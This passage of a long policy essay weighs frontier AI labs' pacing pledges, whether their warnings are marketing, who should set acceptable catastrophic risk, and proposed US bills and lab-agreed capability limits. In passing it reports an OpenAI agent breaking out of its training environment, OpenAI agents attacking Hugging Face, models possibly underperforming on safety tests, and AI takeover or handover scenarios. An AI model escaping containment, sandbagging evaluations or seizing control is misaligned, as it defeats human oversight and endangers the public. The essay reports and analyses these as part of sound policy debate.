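| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The last two figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's own model and so is not an independent check. Gould and Bostock explain that the waits have so little effect because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the longer wait would delay ASI by about a third of a year, whereas Amodei hopes for a year or two.

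Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had thought Amodei wanted to slow down to 50. After reading the new essay, he thinks the speed Amodei wants is closer to 85, and that the sensible thing is to stop the car.

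Judging the delay by the estimate of 2 to 3 days is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Lifland thinks his model slightly understates the effect and buying time was not the main purpose. If the company uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the delay could matter a great deal even if AI progresses just as fast. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety, so it is giving up more than the delay alone suggests.

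Six weeks can also be a large sacrifice for one company but gain the world very little, which supports Amodei's view that a slowdown needs to include everyone. Lifland agrees but draws a different conclusion. He doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence, and America's lead over China is too short for it to slow down alone for long. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. If that failed, and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

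So even this critic would build the dangerous technology as a last resort. He and Amodei disagree about whether the world should first seriously try to stop, and about how safe AI can become without an agreement.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Hubinger's warning came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Axios reported that people widely saw the warning as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing", meaning an attempt to convince buyers that a product is impressive by saying it might kill everyone.

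Alexander has the best evidence against the claim that AI developers warn of catastrophe to promote their companies. He links to a 62-page record of a strategy debate on October 27, 2013, in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei was not working in technology then, and Anthropic would not exist for more than seven years, so he can't have been promoting its shares. Altman and Musk also gave warnings before OpenAI existed, which supports the same conclusion.

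Amodei's 2013 statements show that he did not invent the fear to sell AI. They don't show that his company acts on it, which the MisAnthropic signatories dispute. Many of the signatories are more frightened of AI than he is. They accuse Anthropic of exaggerating its own safety, not the danger, and his 2013 statements don't address that accusation, so critics and defenders often argue about different questions.

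A sincere warning can also be commercially useful. Amodei says many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because of one of its responsible practices, so a reputation for caution evidently helps it compete for staff. Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) notes that the share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the delay and the 14-day wait. Shares move for many reasons, but investors clearly didn't think Anthropic had badly damaged its prospects. If safety measures raise the share price, they are weak evidence that the company is making a sacrifice.

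But some of the warnings would be strange marketing. A company trying to attract investors would not normally want its head of alignment science to say it has no plan for controlling its most important future product. Hubinger probably said it because he believes it. A more plausible criticism is that executives benefit from their researchers' honesty without having to change course very much.

### What leaving proves, and what staying doesn't

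Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left. Kokotajlo had risked $2 million at OpenAI. Someone who only pretended to fear AI would rarely do this, so a costly resignation is strong evidence that the fear is real.

Staying tells us much less than resigning about whether a researcher is sincere. Suppose that one in ten researchers who really fear a catastrophe give up a great deal to resign, compared with one in a thousand of those who are pretending. A sincere researcher is then 100 times more likely to resign than a pretender. But 90% of sincere researchers and 99.9% of pretenders stay, so learning that a researcher has stayed hardly changes the odds that they are sincere. Critics who treat staying as proof of hypocrisy and defenders who treat it as an endorsement of the company are both mistaken.

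Coxon's resignation does not prove that leaving was right, either. Coxon could be sincere and still underestimate how much a careful researcher can do from inside. People with the same fear have made opposite choices. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a foundation, where he had investigated the danger of AI, to help shape Claude's character. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. He joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the week Coxon resigned.

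People who leave a lab can still influence it. Benton went to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Amodei's September essay cites METR as an example of the outside evaluators he wants inside every frontier company. If Bengio's advice led more people to move there, labs would lose careful staff but might gain stricter inspectors. The advice would work badly if their replacements cared less about safety and the inspectors had no power to stop anything.

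### Reasoning or excuse?

Pure fatalism does not explain Amodei's behaviour well, because he has asked rivals, Congress and China to slow down, and a fatalist would see no point in asking. It is harder to tell whether his argument that Anthropic must stay at the front is sound or self-serving, because a careful person and an ambitious one could both reach that conclusion.

An argument that supports the same conclusion whatever happens is a warning sign. Amodei says the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to be useful. In 2026 he describes models as an almost endless "gold mine" for safety research, but now considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He has good reasons for each position, and he now wants to slow down. But it is hard to think of a year in which this reasoning would have led Anthropic to stop.

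The burden of proof has also shifted. In *Core views*, Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. It said it should always act as if this might be true until it had enough evidence to the contrary. Amodei now says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. A lack of evidence called for caution under the first rule, but the second lets the company continue without a plan, as Hubinger says it is doing. To make the second rule meaningful, Anthropic would have to say what evidence would change its mind and let someone without shares in the company judge whether that evidence had been found.

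Anthropic could also promise to match any slowdown that its main rivals accept and outside evaluators can verify. A sincere builder who races only because others do would lose almost nothing by making this promise, since it would have to slow down only if its rivals did too. Someone who mainly wants to win would find reasons to put off making it. Deliberately staying in second place would be a tougher test of sincerity, because Amodei admits that the Race to the Top partly works from that position.

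Amodei delayed training by "at least" six weeks so that Anthropic could meet a higher standard of security and alignment. If the work isn't finished by January and a competitor has just released something better, the company may have to choose between extending the delay and training without meeting that standard.

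## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

If Anthropic has to choose in January between a longer delay and a lower standard, a few people at one company will make a decision that affects everyone else. Häggström compares this kind of decision to a taxi ride. You are in the taxi with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge begins to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you would decline.

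Häggström sees three differences between the driver and Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new model. Nobody has reliable odds for AI, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asks. He thinks all three are reasons for Altman to show more restraint. The higher stakes are a less clear reason than the other two, because the possible benefits of AI also far exceed five minutes.

### Consent

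Doctors may not risk a patient's life without informed consent. Häggström doubts that the same rule would work for AI companies. If every person had a veto, nobody could build a dam or an airport. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would not call a majority vote informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

Häggström asks for democratic consent instead. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in August 2025 he saw no such elections. Even an ideal American election would leave most of the problem unsolved, since Americans make up only about 4% of the people an AI catastrophe would affect. An agreement among many governments would come closer to democratic consent, although plenty of them don't answer to voters.

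The more seriously AI developers take their own estimates of catastrophic risk, the harder it is for them to treat AI as an ordinary product. Most new technologies were introduced without a public vote, and few people think the first carmakers needed one. But those carmakers did not say their product had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, as some AI developers have.

A halt would also affect people who had not agreed to it. A woman with an incurable disease might want to take the risk, and a majority that voted for delay would be taking away her only chance of a cure. Bostrom is right to count this harm. But voters who regret a halt can lift it the following year, while nobody can reverse an extinction. The consent argument doesn't rule out taking the risk, but it does show that the developers shouldn't make that decision.

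### What developers stand to gain

In his AI Frontiers essay, Dan Hendrycks argues that the beliefs of AI company employees are far from representative, and that letting a worldview most people reject guide the technology would be "profoundly undemocratic". He offers little evidence that such beliefs drive the companies. But developers with ordinary values could still accept more risk than the public would, because they gain more if AI succeeds.

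In the decision model, building is better than stopping at any risk below about 9% if success is worth 100, and below 20% if it is worth 250. Suppose the lower value is an ordinary person's and the higher is that of a founder, who would also gain a fortune and a place in history. At a 15% risk, the founder would build and the ordinary person would prefer to stop, even though they agree on the odds and on how bad a catastrophe would be. A factory owner has much the same incentive to pollute when he keeps all the profits but breathes the same smoke as the rest of the town.

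Another weakness of voluntary restraint is that it works only on people who are afraid. A successionist has less reason to hold back, as does anyone who would really take the 80/20 bet that Tristan Harris described, and outsiders can't reliably tell who these people are. It also isn't enough for most labs to behave well. If five labs each have a 90% chance of keeping a promise to pause, and their choices are independent, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%.

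### The limits other industries face

Regulators have put numbers on acceptable risk for decades. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident, which came to about one death per 2 million people a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplaces such as chemical plants, normally allows an industry to impose a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 10,000 on a member of the public. Below that limit, companies must still reduce the risk wherever they reasonably can, until it reaches roughly 1 in a million.

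P(doom) figures usually cover many years, so a comparison requires converting them to annual figures. The table is based on the assumptions that the risk is the same every year and that a catastrophe kills everyone.

| Standard or estimate | Yearly risk of death for one person |
|---|---|
| US goal for people living near a reactor | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| British limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| British limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
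| AI researchers' median of 5% in 2023, spread over 50 years | About 1 in 975 |
| Aaronson's limit of 2%, spread over 10 years | About 1 in 500 |
| Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade | About 1 in 95 |

To meet the British limit, the risk from AI over a decade would have to stay below about 0.1%. Evan Hubinger's figure is about 100 times the British limit and 20,000 times the American goal. Scott Aaronson's limit, though cautious by the standards of the AI debate, is 20 times the risk a British chemical plant may impose on its neighbours.

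These numbers differ in kind, though. Nuclear engineers calculate how often pumps, valves and operators fail, then combine the results and compare them with experience. Hubinger gave a personal judgment about something that has never happened. His figure also covers the whole industry and many decisions that nobody has made yet, while a reactor's operator has to account only for that reactor. Nor are engineers' calculations always right. Five reactor cores have melted at commercial power stations in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one every 4,000, although the American benchmark is one in 10,000. (Three of the five were at Fukushima, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design.)

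The poor quality of AI risk estimates is a weak defence for developers. A regulator would not license a power plant because the company said its risk estimate was only a guess. Häggström, who puts current AI risk well into double digits, thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. A better defence is that AI might bring far greater benefits than a chemical plant, which could justify a higher limit on risk, though somebody would still have to decide how much higher.

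The usual limits also concern one person's chance of dying, and regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. Under the British guidance, the risk of an accident that kills 50 people is intolerable if it's likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. If the limit tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed eight billion people could happen no more than once in 800 billion years, which is nearly 60 times the age of the universe. Nobody could demonstrate that an activity met that limit, so extending the rule this way would ban almost everything. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström calls that "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product, but he won't declare such a risk forbidden on the basis of that calculation.

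He also warns that limiting the risk from each model does not limit the total risk from the industry. If every new model carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases. The big labs and their Chinese rivals could release that many models in a couple of years. A regulator would therefore need to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the companies, because no company can do that for its competitors.

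### What the public thinks

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) collects several polls. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, within a week of Hubinger's warning. In that poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and 17% of all respondents called it almost certain.

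In the same poll, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to carry on. That wording may have nudged people towards a pause by offering a pleasant reason for one. Still, neither side had a majority, and developers who want the public's consent would need far more than 31%. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) mention a more recent poll by their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

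These questions measure fear and impatience better than they measure views on who should decide. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that recent polls found broad support for greater oversight. The public therefore seems unwilling to leave everything to the companies, but "oversight" could mean anything from an annual report to a ban.

SmarterArticles doubts that the fear is strong. About 300 people attended a London protest in February 2026 that its organisers called the largest ever held specifically about AI safety, and 85% of chatbot users in the YouGov survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles adds that AI was not among the 16 worries in a March Gallup survey, but this is weak evidence because Gallup chose the list. The low turnout is better evidence, though many people who are frightened of AI may see no point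 in marching.

Like the developers, many members of the public say that AI could destroy humanity and go on using it. They have a much better excuse than the founder of a lab, because one person's chatbot use hardly affects the danger. But their answers are an unreliable basis for policy if people give them quickly and then forget them. Häggström's condition that voters should understand the subject therefore matters.

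### The developers' side

Developers know the technology better than any official. Senator Adam Schiff of California, who wants Congress to act, says he is "far from an expert" and suspects that some colleagues have learned even less (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). A poorly informed regulator could ban a harmless model and miss a dangerous one.

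Knowing the odds does not by itself qualify someone to decide which odds are acceptable. A surgeon can tell you that an operation has a 5% death rate, but you decide whether to have it. In AI, even the experts don't know the odds, and Häggström gives three reasons why safety tests can't establish them. First, no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter. Second, a clever model might pretend during testing to be weaker than it is, and OpenAI's 2025 safety framework listed this among the abilities OpenAI was not yet testing for. Third, testers have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe.

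A government that took the decision away from the labs might go faster than they would, because governments race too. Asked in September whether he was worried about extinction, President Trump said he was not, and that his concern was what would happen "if we don't win AI". The first atomic test is an uncomfortable precedent, because the US government went ahead with it after some of the physicists had wondered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Their calculations suggested that it almost certainly could not, but in their written report of 1946, completed after the test, they still called further work "highly desirable".

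Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. The story comes from an interview by the novelist Pearl Buck, and other physicists disputed it. If it's true, Compton's limit was thousands of times stricter than Aaronson's. But the project was secret and the public had no say in it, even though an elected government was in charge, so moving a decision from a company to a government doesn't by itself give people a voice.

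A bad motive doesn't refute an argument. Even if Brockman wants to be rich, it may still be true that a less careful lab would take OpenAI's place. Anyone can examine that claim by looking at its competitors. Motives matter more when outsiders have to take a developer's word for something, such as how carefully the company will behave next year or how it will judge a test result that only its staff can see.

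Finally, replacing the developers might change very little. Häggström compares companies that build AI because others will, and because it is profitable, to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. He thinks this behaviour is antisocial and that explaining it doesn't excuse it. But if the incentives produce the behaviour, a kinder chief executive will soon face the same choice. This objection supports changing the incentives, but it is a poor reason to let the current developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

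### Remedies for people you can't read

Since nobody can settle what Altman or Musk really wants, it makes sense to ask how much each remedy depends on the answer.

| Remedy | What it requires of developers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Better leaders | Good motives that survive success | Competition pushes them too |
| Company boards | Willingness to let others overrule them | Staff and investors side with the boss |
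| Voluntary pledges | Keeping a promise when it's expensive | The company rewrites the promise |
| Outside evaluators | Giving real access | The tests miss the danger |
| Liability | Wanting to keep their money | Nobody can sue after an extinction |
| Licensing | Obeying the law | The agency is weak, or wants to win the race |
| Enforceable joint limits | Obeying if their rivals have to | Someone cheats, or the limit measures the wrong thing |

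The first three have already done badly. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman but had to reinstate him, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. Hendrycks's proposal belongs with them because it also depends on picking people with the right beliefs. He expects the government to be able to block utilitarians' influence once AI does most of the research and companies depend less on particular employees. But people can hide their opinions, and a government that screened researchers for their moral philosophy would itself be alarming.

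Liability works best on people who want money. Someone who expects AI to make money meaningless, or hopes to live for 1,000 years, won't worry much about a lawsuit. Courts also can't punish anyone after human extinction. The threat of damages could still make companies more careful if they had to pay for smaller accidents that happen first, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Interest in liability is growing. For example, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue the developers.

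Outside evaluators reduce the need to trust a developer's character, provided that the developer can't choose friendly ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to bring in people from several outside organisations to verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. They would also track how much of its AI research is done by AI alone. The plan is voluntary, so Anthropic could still cancel it. A White House task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. That makes it harder for developers to back out of outside evaluation, but a company that hires its auditor can also replace it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and many of the ratings were far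 too generous.

### The bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues count three serious proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI as of early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards |
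| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A licence before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | Safety standards, liability and limits on the pace of development |

The politics have changed quickly since July, when the original FRONTIER Act had five cosponsors from both parties and was meant to set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explained that the original bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act has also lost its Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, at least for now,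 and Celeste Maloy of the SAFE AI Act is the only Republican formally backing any of the three.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before it released them. The earlier test matters because a model can be dangerous before its release. In September, an AI agent at OpenAI broke out of its training environment, and the company temporarily stopped work on its strongest models. A licence that applies only at release, as Hashim describes the MONITOR Act's, might come too late for such a system.

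The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to writing the stop option into law. The regulator could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim thinks would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. A developer who races only because others do should welcome that. The power to issue emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act's measures would start only 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, nearly a year after the end of the period in which Amodei fears an AI swarm could take over computers across the internet.

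Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than any of these. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence and pause frontier AI development, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons.

A licensing law depends on the agency that carries it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed framework that relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department. The framework's requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. With only about five frontier labs to cover, the institute thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This supports the SAFE AI Act's approach.

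Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the SAFE AI Act, as Hashim describes it, that would be the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, who could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If the president mainly worried about losing the race, the secretary might not be very cautious. But the secretary would at least answer to an elected president and to Congress, unlike an AI company's chief executive. Congress could also write a numerical goal into the law, as the nuclear regulators did for themselves, though someone would then have to work out how to test a model against it.

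Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

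The word "imminent" could greatly weaken the draft, because a company lawyer could argue that Hubinger's 10% within a decade, though certainly foreseeable by Anthropic, isn't imminent. Nuclear and chemical rules, by contrast, apply to accidents that will probably never happen. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible and said the company had argued for them since June. This was a good opportunity for a company that wanted a strong brake on the whole industry, including itself, but Anthropic seems to have asked for a weak one.

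### Limits the labs would agree among themselves

On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed another way to restrain everyone at once, by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same.

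OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores in late November, although this showed competitors where it stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks OpenAI for publishing them and thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures to use. Perplexity can also detect gains from better methods, which a limit on computing power would miss.

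Anthropic answered within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), it published its own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of the score. The score misses much of what makes a model capable, labs could easily game it, and it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect the score, so a lab that had reached its limit could keep making its model more capable.

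Kaplan objects more to the measure than to the idea of a limit. OpenAI's proposal has bigger gaps. As Constantin notes, it sets no first limit, names no inspector and includes no penalty, so it is still a voluntary pledge. OpenAI says that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost" and that shared rules would keep careful labs from falling behind. An enforceable limit would help exactly this kind of developer, so it's odd that the proposal leaves out enforcement. The SAFE AI Act could supply some, because the regulator could turn an agreed limit into a legal one, though the Act would not cover Chinese labs.

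If the labs chose a limit together, they would still be the ones deciding how much risk to accept. Five companies could honestly keep to an agreement that most voters would consider reckless. OpenAI makes a welcome concession in its post that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it doesn't explain how.

### The November dispute

A few days earlier, AI leaders had argued in public about whether people should eventually let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. Mills had reported that some Anthropic employees expect this and that many of them favour it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman called the idea of a gradual handover terrible. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that expecting a handover is extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, though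 not all of them like the idea.

The report about Anthropic's staff relies on unnamed sources, but Amodei's earlier remarks are on record. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, he said that where lives or safety depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also imagined AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to humans, and in *Machines of Loving Grace* he described a possible economy in which AI systems hand out resources. Mills also mentions an old slide from a court case that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", though a slogan on an old slide is weak evidence of what anyone believes now. Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they will make worse decisions.

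Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him saying that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposes letting AI govern, but distinguishes this from letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism. The criticism is fair, since OpenAI and Meta are also building systems that do more and more work without people.

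Amodei's distinction is useful, but delegating enough tasks to AI can amount to letting it govern. If AI drafts every budget, court ruling and military plan, and officials sign them because they can't find a mistake, the officials have only formal authority. Yuval Noah Harari has said that his biggest fear is of this sort, a world where nobody understands finance or politics any more. It might be more useful to ask whether people could reverse the decision. A city can bring back human drivers, but a country that had forgotten how to run its power grid, or whose AI controlled the army, might be unable to undo the change. A voluntary handover that couldn't be undone would end in the same permanent loss of control as a hostile takeover.

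Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy and said that faster decisions would not justify either. The same principle applies to AI companies. Part of his case for staying at the frontier is the security argument that authoritarian states must not get there first, but no electorate has approved the risk this involves. He could reply that Anthropic breaks no law and that he has asked Congress to pass one. Until Congress does, he and a few competitors are making a decision that, by his own standard, needs a democratic mandate.
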